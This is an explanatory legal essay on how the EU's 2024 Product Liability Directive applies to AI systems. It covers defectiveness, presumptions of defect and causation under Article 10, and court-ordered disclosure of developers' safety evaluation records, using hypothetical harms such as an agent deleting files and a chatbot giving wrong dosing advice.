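# Could safety evaluation evidence rebut a presumption of defect in AI product liability suits?

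## What do the new EU liability rules say about harm caused by AI?

Product liability law decides when the maker of a product must pay people the product has harmed. In the European Union, it has been based since 1985 on Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024; the 2024 Directive) replaces it and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the new rules into their own law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so as of early December 2026 no court has applied them to an AI system.

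The company that makes an AI system (the developer) will usually have run safety evaluations before release, which are planned tests of whether the system behaves dangerously. Suppose a developer builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It might hire a tester to spend a week trying to get the chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, a method called red-teaming. The tester would keep transcripts of every conversation and notes on which ones went wrong. The developer might also run an automated test that puts several thousand questions about overdoses to the chatbot and records each question, answer and grade, along with the failure rate for that version. Someone then writes up the results, perhaps for publication, and someone else signs a memo accepting the failures that remain. All of these documents are evaluation records. Their value as evidence depends on what the court has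 to decide.

### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence suit, the claimant has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, for instance by skipping an obvious test. Under liability without fault, the claimant does not have to show this.

An AI system that controls a domestic boiler might override the temperature limit and scald a tenant. If the tenant sues in negligence, the developer can answer that its engineers tested the controller for months with the best methods available. The claim fails if the court agrees that nobody could reasonably have asked for more. In a product liability suit, that answer is largely irrelevant because the court judges the controller, not the engineers. The developer is liable if the controller was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, however careful its staff were. The European Parliament and Council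 defend this rule in recital 2 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a directive's binding articles) as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly.

Under Article 10 of the 2024 Directive, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, all to the standard of proof in her national law. Damage is the easiest of these for the tenant to prove. To show what was wrong with the controller, and that this fault rather than a worn valve caused the scald, she needs information that the developer holds. The Directive therefore allows courts to order disclosure of evidence and, in set circumstances, to presume the defect or the causal link unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

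Under these rules, an evaluation record that proves only diligence does little for a developer, because the court must decide whether the product is defective. A record of how the controller behaves near its temperature limit bears directly on that question.

Claimants can still sue for negligence, because Article 2 leaves other national claims untouched. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that in Germany, fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code runs alongside the strict regime. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

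### The test of defectiveness

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. Under recital 30, the court should analyse objectively what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the claimant hoped for. Defectiveness depends on safety rather than fitness for use, so a translation app is not defective merely because it translates clumsily.

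The court must take all circumstances into account. Article 7 lists nine, and several of them fit AI closely.

The first is how the developer presents the product, including its instructions. According to recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning under the chat window about possible mistakes probably does little to protect the developer of an otherwise unsafe assistant.

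Reasonably foreseeable use also counts, and it includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The drafters' examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the foreseeable behaviour of children. A teenager who lies about their age to a companion chatbot seems similar. It is much less clear whether the term covers a user who spends hours constructing a prompt to break the chatbot's safeguards, and courts will have to decide.

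Then there is learning. Courts must consider how a product's safety changes if it can go on learning or acquire new features after release. The European Parliament and Council are blunt about this in recital 32: a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. "Nobody programmed it to do that" is therefore no answer to a claim that an AI system is defective. (A separate defence covers defects that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made undiscoverable.)

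The court also considers the other products likely to work with this one, which matters for an AI agent connected to someone's email and door lock. It looks at the needs of the intended users, the applicable safety requirements, and any recall, although under recital 34 a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so. The drafters had smoke alarms in mind, and a filter sold to keep self-harm material away from children might well qualify too.

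Two further rules could matter a good deal for AI. Article 7(3) bars a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists or comes later, so releasing a safer model does not by itself make a developer's earlier model defective. Recital 30 helps claimants by allowing a court to find a product defective without establishing its actual defectiveness if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. Thousands of people may use the same version of a hosted AI model, so this rule might apply to it by analogy, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

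### Control after release

Under the older law, the key date was when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Manufacturers lose control of a product like a kettle once it leaves the factory, but they can keep changing software after release. The European Parliament and Council accounted for this in Article 4's definition of manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies, authorises or consents to updates, added components or modifications, or if it is simply able to supply updates, itself or through someone else. Under that definition, the developer of a chatbot that runs on its own servers keeps control for as long as the service operates.

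A manufacturer's control over a product affects its liability in two ways. First, courts assess defectiveness as of the moment the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after launch. Second, the manufacturer can lose a standard defence. It normally escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect lies in software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a related digital service or a substantial modification, provided that these are within the manufacturer's control. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a German technology news report, that this is because manufacturers can still respond to safety problems after the sale.

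For software under the manufacturer's control, the adopted text also covers the period after market placement. IBF Solutions took the opposite view in an outlook on the reform, writing that European product liability law would continue to exclude this period.

Under recital 51, however, the 2024 Directive creates no duty to provide updates, and a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security fix if the owner failed to install the one it supplied. Still, a test report from launch week describes the system only as it was then. If the developer has changed the model six times since, a court may reasonably ask which version the report covers.

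### Who is liable

The first party liable for a defective AI system is its developer. Recital 13 treats the developer or producer of software as a manufacturer, and expressly includes providers of AI systems as defined in the AI Act (the EU's safety regulation for AI). This applies even if the system is free, because "making available on the market" includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity.

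Other companies can also become manufacturers, either by putting their name or trademark on a product or by substantially modifying it outside the original manufacturer's control. An insurer that offers customers a health assistant under its own brand is a manufacturer of that assistant, even if another company built all of it. Where product safety law sets no threshold for substantial modification, Article 4 sets a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or raise the level of risk. A company that trains a general chatbot further on psychotherapy transcripts and sells it as a counsellor could plausibly meet both parts.

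Many AI products contain a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' systems. Such a model appears to fit the definition of a component, which includes intangible items. If the model is defective and makes the finished product defective, the injured person can claim from both the model's developer and the company that integrated it, and each can be liable for the whole loss. The developer has a defence if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the integrator's instructions.

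If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive also lets claimants sue defendants who are easier to reach: the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative and, if the EU has neither, the fulfilment service provider. The last category fits AI badly because a fulfilment service provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and a chatbot used in a browser needs none of them. If an American developer deals directly with European users, there may be no importer either, which leaves the authorised representative and the developer. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable only if they fail to identify a responsible company within a month of a request.

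A business that only uses AI does not seem to count as a manufacturer. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian entrepreneur who builds software, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and is not a manufacturer because she places no product on the market. Januschewsky treats self-built tools for purely personal use the same way, but this is less certain. Article 4 counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and a product's first use in the course of a commercial activity can amount to "putting into service". A logistics company that builds an AI system to steer its own forklifts could therefore fall under the rules.

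The new rules don't cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, this exemption ends if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Under recital 15, a company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

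### Which harms count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. These are death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Recital 21 describes this as certified harm that is serious enough to affect the victim's overall health and could require treatment. A diagnosed depressive disorder could qualify, but distress after an unpleasant conversation with a chatbot does not. The claimant would still have to link the disorder to a defect.

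The new rules cover damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, so a laptop used for both work and family photographs is covered. They never cover damage to the defective product itself. Januschewsky points out that they drop the old 500-euro deductible for property damage. The rule for data is stricter, since any professional use rules out compensation. If an AI agent wipes a family's photo archive, the family can claim the cost of recovery, but if a free backup exists, there may be no material loss to compensate. A company whose customer database is wiped by the same agent has no claim under these rules.

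The 2024 Directive's list of compensable damage omits some of the best-known complaints about AI. In recital 24, the European Parliament and Council state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability under the Directive. An investor whose AI adviser loses her savings, a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool, and a patient whose records leak must seek compensation under other laws. Developers test for bias and leaks of personal data, but those results will seldom be relevant to damage the Directive covers.

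If the damage qualifies, the developer cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person. The developer also owes the full amount when a third party contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who got in through a defect in the product. The injured person's own negligence can reduce the award.

### Software, information and the chatbot's answer

Januschewsky writes that the old argument over whether software is a product has ended. That is correct for software itself, but it is still disputed whether what a chatbot tells its user counts as a product.

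The difficulty comes from recital 13, where the European Parliament and Council state that software is a product however it is supplied, but that information is not. Product liability should therefore not apply to the content of digital files, such as media files and e-books, or to the mere source code of software. In lecture slides, BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, applies the same distinction to the German government's bill, listing AI systems as software and excluding the mere content of digital files.

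The leading case is *Krone* (C-65/20), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in June 2021 under the 1985 Directive. An Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of the correct two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper and its accuracy was not one of the paper's characteristics.

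If a chatbot gives the horseradish advice, the developer will argue that the same reasoning applies, because the user acted on a false statement and the harm came from information, which recital 13 excludes. The claimant will answer that a newspaper prints words that a person wrote, whereas a chatbot's words result directly from running the software. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". On this view, the defect is in the system that produces such answers, rather than in the answer itself.

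The claimant's reading looks stronger. The binding definition of a product in Article 4 includes software and has no exception for what software displays. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 32 also states that people may legitimately expect a product's software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and almost all of a chatbot's behaviour is text. The developer still has a reasonable argument. If every harmful sentence from a machine counts as a product defect, an encyclopaedia app and a printed encyclopaedia with the same mistake fall under different rules, and a court may hesitate to accept that.

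How much *Krone* helps an AI developer will depend largely on how the AI caused the harm. An AI agent that deletes files, or the controller that overheats the boiler, causes harm by acting, so *Krone* gives its developer little help. A companion chatbot that deepens a user's depression over months of conversation is a less obvious case, but the claimant need not argue that anything it wrote was false. Wrong advice that a person reads, believes and follows is closest to the newspaper column. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU, and it has not yet had a case.

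### Dates and national law

The 2024 Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording of Article 2 was "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 kept the 1985 Directive in force for products from before that date. Read literally, neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), dated 7 May 2026, closed this gap by correcting the date. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give the old date.

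An AI system already on the market when the new rules take effect stays under the 1985 Directive, at least initially. This is a problem for claimants because it was disputed whether software counted as a product under that Directive. But AI services change constantly, and under the new Directive a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Recital 40 says the modification can come through an update or an AI system's continuous learning, and the product then counts as made available when the change occurs. A 2024 chatbot whose developer replaces the underlying model in 2027 could therefore come under the new rules, though how large the change must be is an open question.

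A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification starts a new expiry period.

Germany has enacted its new product liability law. The Bundestag was due to vote on 8 October 2026, according to the parliament's notice, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026). A press release the next day, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed that week. Januschewsky dates its publication in the Federal Law Gazette to 27 October. The law applies from 9 December and is, according to Nicolas, the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

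Austria is late in implementing the 2024 Directive. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 November. Januschewsky reports that on 4 December the parliament's website showed neither a government bill nor a vote. A directive that a state has not implemented does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so until the new act passes, an Austrian claimant would have to rely on the existing act of 1988. Once the implementation deadline has passed, judges must read that act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. Januschewsky advises software makers to prepare as if the new law already applied.

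## When must a court presume that an AI product is defective?

The claimant bears the burden of proof under the 2024 Directive, but Article 10 eases it through rebuttable presumptions. If the claimant proves one fact (the triggering fact), the court must treat another fact as true unless the defendant disproves it.

The tenant with the overheating boiler might use a plumber's report and the thermostat's log to prove that the controller heated the water to 90 degrees on an ordinary evening. That is a triggering fact. The presumed fact is that the controller is defective, which she might otherwise need an engineer and the source code to prove.

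A presumption matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Normally, the tenant loses if the judge cannot tell whether the controller is defective. Once a presumption applies, any doubt left at the end counts against the developer, as Rimkutė explains in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2025).

The developer can prevent the presumption from arising by casting doubt on the triggering fact, for instance by showing that the thermostat was misreading. If the tenant proves that fact, the developer has to rebut the presumption by proving that the controller was not defective. Contesting the triggering fact is easier, because the tenant has the burden of proving it and the developer only has to leave the judge unsure.

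Article 10 contains four routes to a presumption of defectiveness, and a claimant needs only one.

| Route | Triggering fact | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose | The developer does not hand over relevant evidence that it had to disclose | Article 10(2)(a) |
| Breach of a safety requirement | The product breaks a mandatory product safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Article 10(2)(b) |
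| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances | Article 10(2)(c) |
| Excessive difficulty | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, and shows that a defect is likely | Article 10(4) |

Rimkutė traces these routes to different problems of proof. A developer that withholds evidence makes proof impossible for the claimant. The excessive difficulty route covers facts that nobody can establish with confidence, even with all the evidence available. In general experience, a breach of a safety rule or an obvious malfunction usually means that the product is defective.

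### Obvious malfunction

The European Parliament and Council illustrate this route in recital 46 with a glass bottle that explodes during reasonably foreseeable use. They consider it unnecessarily burdensome to make a claimant prove a defect whose existence is "undisputed" in the circumstances. "Undisputed" probably means that no reasonable person who knew what happened would doubt that something was wrong with the product. If it meant that the company had to accept that the product was defective, the rule would rarely apply, because companies usually dispute that when they are sued.

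Common-law courts have long reasoned this way under *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Rimkutė repeats the textbook examples: bags of flour do not normally fall from warehouse windows, and buns do not normally contain stones. Her AI example is an autonomous cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates and injures its user. The user would not have to find the fault in the robot's control logic.

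Foreseeable use is fairly broad under recital 46. It covers the use the manufacturer describes, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Someone harmed while using a coding assistant to write ransomware would have trouble showing that this use was lawful, as the third category requires.

An AI agent that deletes files unasked seems to fit this route well. Suppose a woman tells an agent to sort her holiday photographs by date, and it erases them. The log contains a delete command she never requested, and nobody needs to know why the model produced it. Her case is harder if she typed "clean up this folder", because the developer can then argue that the agent did roughly what she asked and that a misunderstanding is not an obvious malfunction.

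Even the clear case may seldom reach a court. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) expects that lost private data will not usually lead to a substantial claim, because German law compensates only the financial loss, such as the cost of buying an e-book again. But an agent that unlocks a front door or turns on an oven could cause far more expensive damage.

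Subtly bad advice is hardly an obvious malfunction if an expert has to explain what went wrong. Suppose an assistant tells a man with weak kidneys to take a painkiller every four hours when he should wait eight. The answer looks just like a correct one, and it might take a pharmacologist to spot the mistake. The man would have to prove the defect directly or rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

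Wagner argues that such a claim would fail earlier, because even grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot is information and so falls outside product liability. He thinks the concept of a defect is badly suited to weighing freedom of information against personality rights. That concern is stronger for a defamatory answer than for a wrong dose, where there is much less to weigh. He also accepts that the Court of Justice's main argument in *Krone*, that the 1985 Directive did not cover services, is weaker now that the new rules cover some of them. His conclusion rests on a recital rather than a binding article, but a national court could well follow it until the Court of Justice rules.

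Blatantly bad advice is harder to classify. If the assistant tells the man to take forty tablets at once, anyone can see that something is wrong. But unlike someone hurt by an exploding bottle, the man had a chance to notice the problem, so a court might find him at fault and reduce or refuse his award. The developer's argument about fault would be much weaker if the user were a child or in a mental health crisis.

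Errors that the developer expected are also a problem. An app that checks moles for signs of cancer might miss one melanoma in twenty, and its developer might say so in the instructions. If the app misses one, the developer can argue that it didn't malfunction, because it performed as described. The maker of a bottle that explodes can't argue this, because bottles aren't sold with a stated rate of explosion. The app could still be defective despite the warning, but a single miss does not make the defect obvious.

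Part of the difficulty is that the bottle example suggests a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from its intended design. Rimkutė notes that such defects are comparatively easy to establish because consumers can expect almost full conformity with a safe design, whereas design defects depend more on context. A hosted AI model is the same for everyone using a given version, so its failures will mostly be failures of design. Article 10(2)(c) does not exclude design defects, but courts will probably find it easiest to apply when an AI system does something that no version of the product should ever do.

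### Excessive difficulty

Many disputes over AI will not involve a malfunction as obvious as an exploding bottle. Article 10(4) is for claimants who have seen the developer's evidence and still cannot prove their case. If its conditions are met, the court "shall" presume the defect, the causal link or both. The court has discretion only in deciding whether those conditions are met.

Disclosure comes first, because the presumption applies "despite the disclosure of evidence". A developer that defies a disclosure order already faces a presumption for that reason, so excessive difficulty is mainly a risk for developers that cooperate. (The text does not settle whether a claimant who never asked for disclosure can use this route.)

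Disclosing more evidence does not necessarily reduce the risk of a presumption. CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), a law firm's commentary from France, warns that manufacturers may disclose so much that they overwhelm the claimant. Under recital 48, the complexity of the data the claimant must analyse counts towards excessive difficulty. A developer that delivers two million unsorted test transcripts may therefore help the claimant qualify for the presumption.

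The claimant must then argue that proof is excessively difficult. Suppose a man is diagnosed with a depressive disorder after eight months of daily conversations with a companion chatbot. He has his chat history, and the developer has given him its test results. To prove a defect, he might still have to explain why the model kept encouraging him to avoid his friends, and show that a reasonably safe model would not have done so.

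Recital 48 lists several factors for the court to consider, most of which arise in his case. They include the complexity of the product, the technology (such as machine learning), the data and the causal link. Examples of a complex causal link include one that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system".

Under Recital 48, the claimant must present arguments for the difficulty but does not have to prove it. In a claim about an AI system, the claimant need not explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. Requiring this explanation would defeat the purpose, since anyone who could give it would hardly need the presumption.

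The developer can contest the claimed difficulty of proof. Courts assess that difficulty case by case, and machine learning is one factor, so a claim does not qualify simply because the product contains AI. In the case of the deleted photographs, the log already shows what happened, and explaining the model's inner workings would add little. A developer might also show that an independent expert could settle the disputed point with an affordable test. Well-organised evaluation records could help here, before any presumption arises, although records clear enough to make proof easy might also prove the claimant's case.

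Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2025), written by lawyers at a large commercial firm, calls this provision "sweeping" and warns of a considerable risk that courts will declare proof too difficult instead of taking evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a judge may avoid a long dispute between experts that way. But even if the court finds proof too difficult, the presumption applies only if the claimant also shows that a defect is likely.

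### What does "likely" mean?

The 2024 Directive does not define "likely", and no court has interpreted it in this setting. The best evidence of its meaning is in recital 48, where the European Parliament and Council state that the "high degree of probability" national courts often demand would undermine the right to compensation in such cases. "Likely" must therefore mean a lower probability than that.

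"Likely" should also mean more than "plausible", the standard for obtaining disclosure under Article 9. If the two words meant the same, any claimant who qualified for disclosure would already have met the "likely" test. The Court of Justice has interpreted plausibility in competition law, where claimants can also ask for disclosure. Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases* reports that these claimants need not show that the conditions for liability are "more likely than not" to be met. If the same holds for product liability, a claim can be plausible at a probability below 50%, and "likely" lies somewhere between plausibility and a high degree of probability.

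Freshfields reads "likely" as a lower standard than probability, but the German government seems to read it differently. In February it sent parliament a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Its § 20(3) uses *wahrscheinlich*, the ordinary German word for "probable". According to the explanatory notes, proof of probability is enough.

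The bill also uses a different verb for excessive difficulty. The court "proceeds on the basis" (*wird ausgegangen*) that the defect or causal link exists, whereas it "presumes" (*vermutet*) under the routes in Article 10(2) and for presumed causation. This suggests that the drafters saw Article 10(4) as closer to a lower standard of proof than to an ordinary presumption, and Rimkutė also describes it as a reduction in the standard. Under Article 10(5) of the Directive, however, the defendant may rebut it like the others.

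How much this helps a claimant depends on where she sues. A German judge must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, which takes far more than a 51% chance. Irish courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant wins if her account is more likely true than not. Judges do not usually attach percentages to their findings, but suppose a judge in each country put the chance of a defect at 60%. Under the ordinary rules, the claimant would lose in Germany and win in Ireland. If "likely" means more than 50%, Article 10(4) would let her win in Germany too, but it would make no difference in Ireland, where she would win without it.

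"Likely" would help an Irish claimant only if it meant less than 50%, but the court would then have to presume a defect that it thinks probably does not exist, which stretches the word's ordinary meaning. "More likely than not" is the more natural reading, and it fits the concern stated in recital 48 about courts requiring a high degree of probability. Under that reading, however, a rule meant to harmonise the law would make a large difference in some member states and almost none in others. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

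A further difficulty is that showing the AI system probably made a mistake is not enough, because not every mistake is a defect. The man with the companion chatbot might easily persuade a court that the model encouraged his isolation, but he would also have to show that a model which does this is probably less safe than the public may expect. Rimkutė considers a system that causes physical harm through a decision nobody can fully reconstruct, and concludes that the claimant can succeed without identifying the precise flaw in the algorithm, as long as a defect probably contributed to the harm.

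### The presumption of causation

The claimant must also prove that the defect caused the damage. Article 10(3) requires the court to presume this causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Under recital 47, what is typical depends mainly on similar cases.

This works well for familiar accidents. One would expect a boiler controller that ignores its temperature limit to cause scalding. In Rimkutė's example, an AI-operated drone with a known navigation defect crashes, and the owner of the damaged property does not have to prove that the defect caused the crash.

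It works less well for harms that are new or have many causes. Courts have few companion chatbot cases to compare, and people become depressed for many reasons. The man in that case would probably have to use Article 10(4) again, this time to show that the defect is a likely cause of his illness. That provision covers defectiveness, causation or both, so a claimant who has enough difficulty proving each could benefit twice.

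Developers may worry that a court could presume both defect and causation even when it is unlikely that a defect caused the harm. Suppose the court finds a 60% chance that the chatbot is defective and, if it is, a 60% chance that the defect caused the illness. Both are likely if the threshold is 50%, but the chance that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness is only 36%. Ordinary civil claims have the same problem, since courts tend to consider each element separately, but a high standard of proof keeps it small. If the figure for each element is 90%, the chance of both is 81%. A developer could reasonably ask the court to consider defect and causation together before it applies both presumptions, and the phrase "all the relevant circumstances" in Article 10(4) gives the court room to do so.

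Article 10(3) applies once a claimant has "established" that the product is defective, but the drafters did not specify whether an unrebutted presumption of defectiveness is enough. It probably is, because a court treats a presumed fact as true unless it is rebutted. If so, a claimant could prove a breach of a safety rule and have the court presume first the defect and then the causal link.

### From a vaccine case to Article 10

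The idea of inferring a defect from surrounding facts is older than the 2024 Directive. Its best-known source is *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in June 2017. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), a Frenchman known as Mr W received a hepatitis B vaccine between late 1998 and mid-1999. He fell ill in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer in 2006, and he died in 2011.

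The Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease. France's highest civil court then asked whether a judge could rely on circumstantial evidence. Mr W had been in excellent health, had no family history of the disease and had become ill soon after the injections.

The Court of Justice held that a judge could find a product defective if the evidence was "serious, specific and consistent". After considering the producer's evidence and arguments, the judge also had to find that a defect was the most plausible explanation for the harm. The Court reasoned that requiring certain proof from medical research would make some claims impossible and undermine the 1985 Directive. It said that timing, the absence of a personal or family history of the illness, and a significant number of similar reports might together be enough.

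In *Defective By Design*, Cutajar (2026) calls *Sanofi Pasteur* a precursor of the new presumptions. That description fits the Court's reasoning, but Article 10 goes further. The ruling allowed judges to draw an inference but still required a sufficiently high degree of probability. The Court also held that national lawmakers and courts could not treat causation as automatically proved whenever a claimant presented certain predetermined facts, because this would undermine the burden of proof in the 1985 Directive. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link when its conditions are met, and Article 10(4) accepts a lower probability. The EU legislature could do this because it was replacing the 1985 Directive, which had limited what member states could do.

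*Sanofi Pasteur* may still show courts what evidence makes an AI defect likely. The man with the chatbot could point out that his illness began soon after an update, that he had no history of depression, and that many other users reported the same thing. The developer could respond with its evaluation records. If *Sanofi Pasteur* is a guide, the judge should consider those records before deciding whether a defect is likely. The developer would then only need to stop the claimant from showing that a defect is likely, which is easier than proving that the chatbot was not defective.

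### Does Article 10 reverse the burden of proof?

*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) records that experts and academics had suggested reversing the burden of proof as one way to help victims of AI systems. They did so before the European Commission published its proposal for the new Directive in September 2022. Jones Day's *Reversal of Burden of Proof* (2023) called the rules on proof the most disputed part of that proposal.

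In recital 48 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council write that the lower threshold keeps the apportionment of risk fair "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Under Article 10, the tenant must first prove a fact that triggers the presumption. Under a true reversal, she would only have to prove that the boiler scalded her, and the developer would then have to prove that the controller was safe.

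Practising lawyers disagree about how much this difference matters. Freshfields expects that the presumptions may lead to "a de facto reversal of the burden of proof". In *Ten Things to Know About the European Union's New Product Liability Directive*, Faegre Drinker writes more cautiously that the rules "may shift" the burden under certain conditions, and that this is probably their most worrying feature for defendants. Cutajar stresses that claimants must still prove their case, though she agrees that the presumptions favour them.

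Rimkutė argues that the presumptions add a third element of strictness to product liability. The 1985 Directive was already strict in two respects, since it replaced fault with defectiveness and allowed only a few defences. She compares the presumptions to laws that presume a defendant's fault, which remain formally fault-based but often produce much the same results as strict liability. On her account, the burden of proof can shift even though the law does not reverse it from the outset.

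That account fits the text best, but courts will have to decide how much claimants must prove in practice. The presumption for obvious malfunction shifts the burden only modestly, because the claimant must first show an event that already points to a defect. Article 10(4) could have a much larger effect. If judges accept a mere mention of machine learning as proof of difficulty, and the injury itself as proof that a defect is likely, AI developers will in practice carry the burden from the start. If judges require the kind of evidence that Mr W's family brought, claimants will still have much to prove.

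## What safety records can a court order a developer to hand over?

Someone harmed by an AI system can usually save the conversation or photograph the damage, but only the developer has its internal test results. Article 9 of the 2024 Directive lets a claimant ask the court to order the developer to disclose them, and a developer that disobeys faces a presumption of defectiveness.

### The claimant's request

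Suppose the man with weak kidneys followed his AI assistant's advice to take a painkiller every four hours instead of every eight. After two weeks he went to hospital with kidney failure, and he then sued the developer. Suppose also that the court treats the advice as the output of a product, so the exclusion for information does not end his claim.

Before he can see any of the developer's records, the claimant has to present facts and evidence that make his claim plausible. His word alone is not enough, but a saved copy of the conversation, the hospital's letter and the leaflet from the packet probably are. In the notes to its bill, the Bundesregierung (Germany's federal government) writes that a claimant will usually meet this requirement if he gives a coherent account of every element of the claim and there are concrete indications of "a certain probability" that he is entitled to compensation.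 It cites a 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on competition claims. The threshold is low, but requiring a high probability would limit disclosure to claimants who have little need for it.

The records must also be relevant and at the developer's disposal. Test results on painkiller doses for the version he used are clearly relevant, but results on whether the assistant will write malware are not. Freshfields points out that Article 9 covers more than documents, so a court may order a developer to disclose technical information, findings from monitoring the product, or information about similar products. Information about similar products could matter a good deal for AI, because a developer may have tested last month's version of a model thoroughly but hardly tested this month's.

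Disclosure must then be necessary and proportionate. The court weighs the interests of both parties and third parties, and under recital 42 it should prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant information. It would reject a request for every safety document the company has ever produced, but would probably allow one for the dosing tests on a single version.

Article 9(6) also lets the court require the developer to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. For the dosing tests, this might mean a spreadsheet of questions, answers and grades with a note on how the grading worked, instead of files that only the developer's own software can open. According to Freshfields, the rule is meant to let claimants use the evidence without relying on experts. That seems optimistic for AI, because if a table shows that 2% of answers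 were dangerous, the man may still need an expert to tell him whether 2% is unusual.

### What the developer can request

Under Article 9(2), a developer can also request evidence from the claimant if it presents facts and evidence showing that it needs the material to counter the claim. The same limits of necessity and proportionality apply.

In the boiler case, the developer might ask for the thermostat's settings and a list of the other devices connected to the controller. In the painkiller case, the developer may already have the conversation on its servers. But the man might have deleted it, run the assistant on his own computer, or given the court only a few screenshots. The developer would want the full chat history and any standing instructions he had given the assistant. If he never mentioned his kidneys, the assistant may have given him the correct interval for a healthy adult,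 four hours, and the dispute would be about whether it should have asked.

The developer of the companion chatbot could make more intrusive requests for the user's conversations with other chatbots and for his medical records, to check whether his depression began before he opened the app. A court would probably order disclosure of at least some of the medical records, because they bear directly on causation. It might well refuse to order disclosure of the other conversations unless the developer can point to something specific in them.

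Article 10(2)(a) of the 2024 Directive creates a presumption against a defendant who withholds evidence, but the Directive contains no matching presumption against a claimant. National law determines what happens if a claimant refuses to hand over his chat history. A German judge, who is free to decide how much weight evidence deserves, could hold the refusal against him.

### Compiling records and running new tests

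The developer may have the relevant data but no document containing the figure the claimant needs. For example, it might hold 40,000 graded answers about painkillers from six test runs but never have calculated the failure rate for questions that mention kidney disease. Under recital 42, a court can order the defendant to create documents *ex novo* (from scratch) "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". The court could therefore order the developer to pick out the kidney questions and count the failures.

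This rule follows competition law. In *PACCAR* (C-163/21), buyers of trucks affected by a cartel asked the manufacturers for lists of truck models, sorted by year and characteristics, with their prices. The manufacturers objected that they would have to create these documents. In November 2022 the Court of Justice held that a party can be required to create documents by compiling or classifying information, knowledge or data it already has, as long as disclosure is limited to what is relevant, necessary and proportionate.

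The German government cites *PACCAR* and uses its wording, including "knowledge", in the notes to the bill. Recital 42 mentions only "available evidence", which is arguably narrower. The difference could matter if nobody recorded which safety filter was active on the day of the man's conversation but two engineers remember. Under the *PACCAR* wording, the court could probably order the developer to write down what the engineers know.

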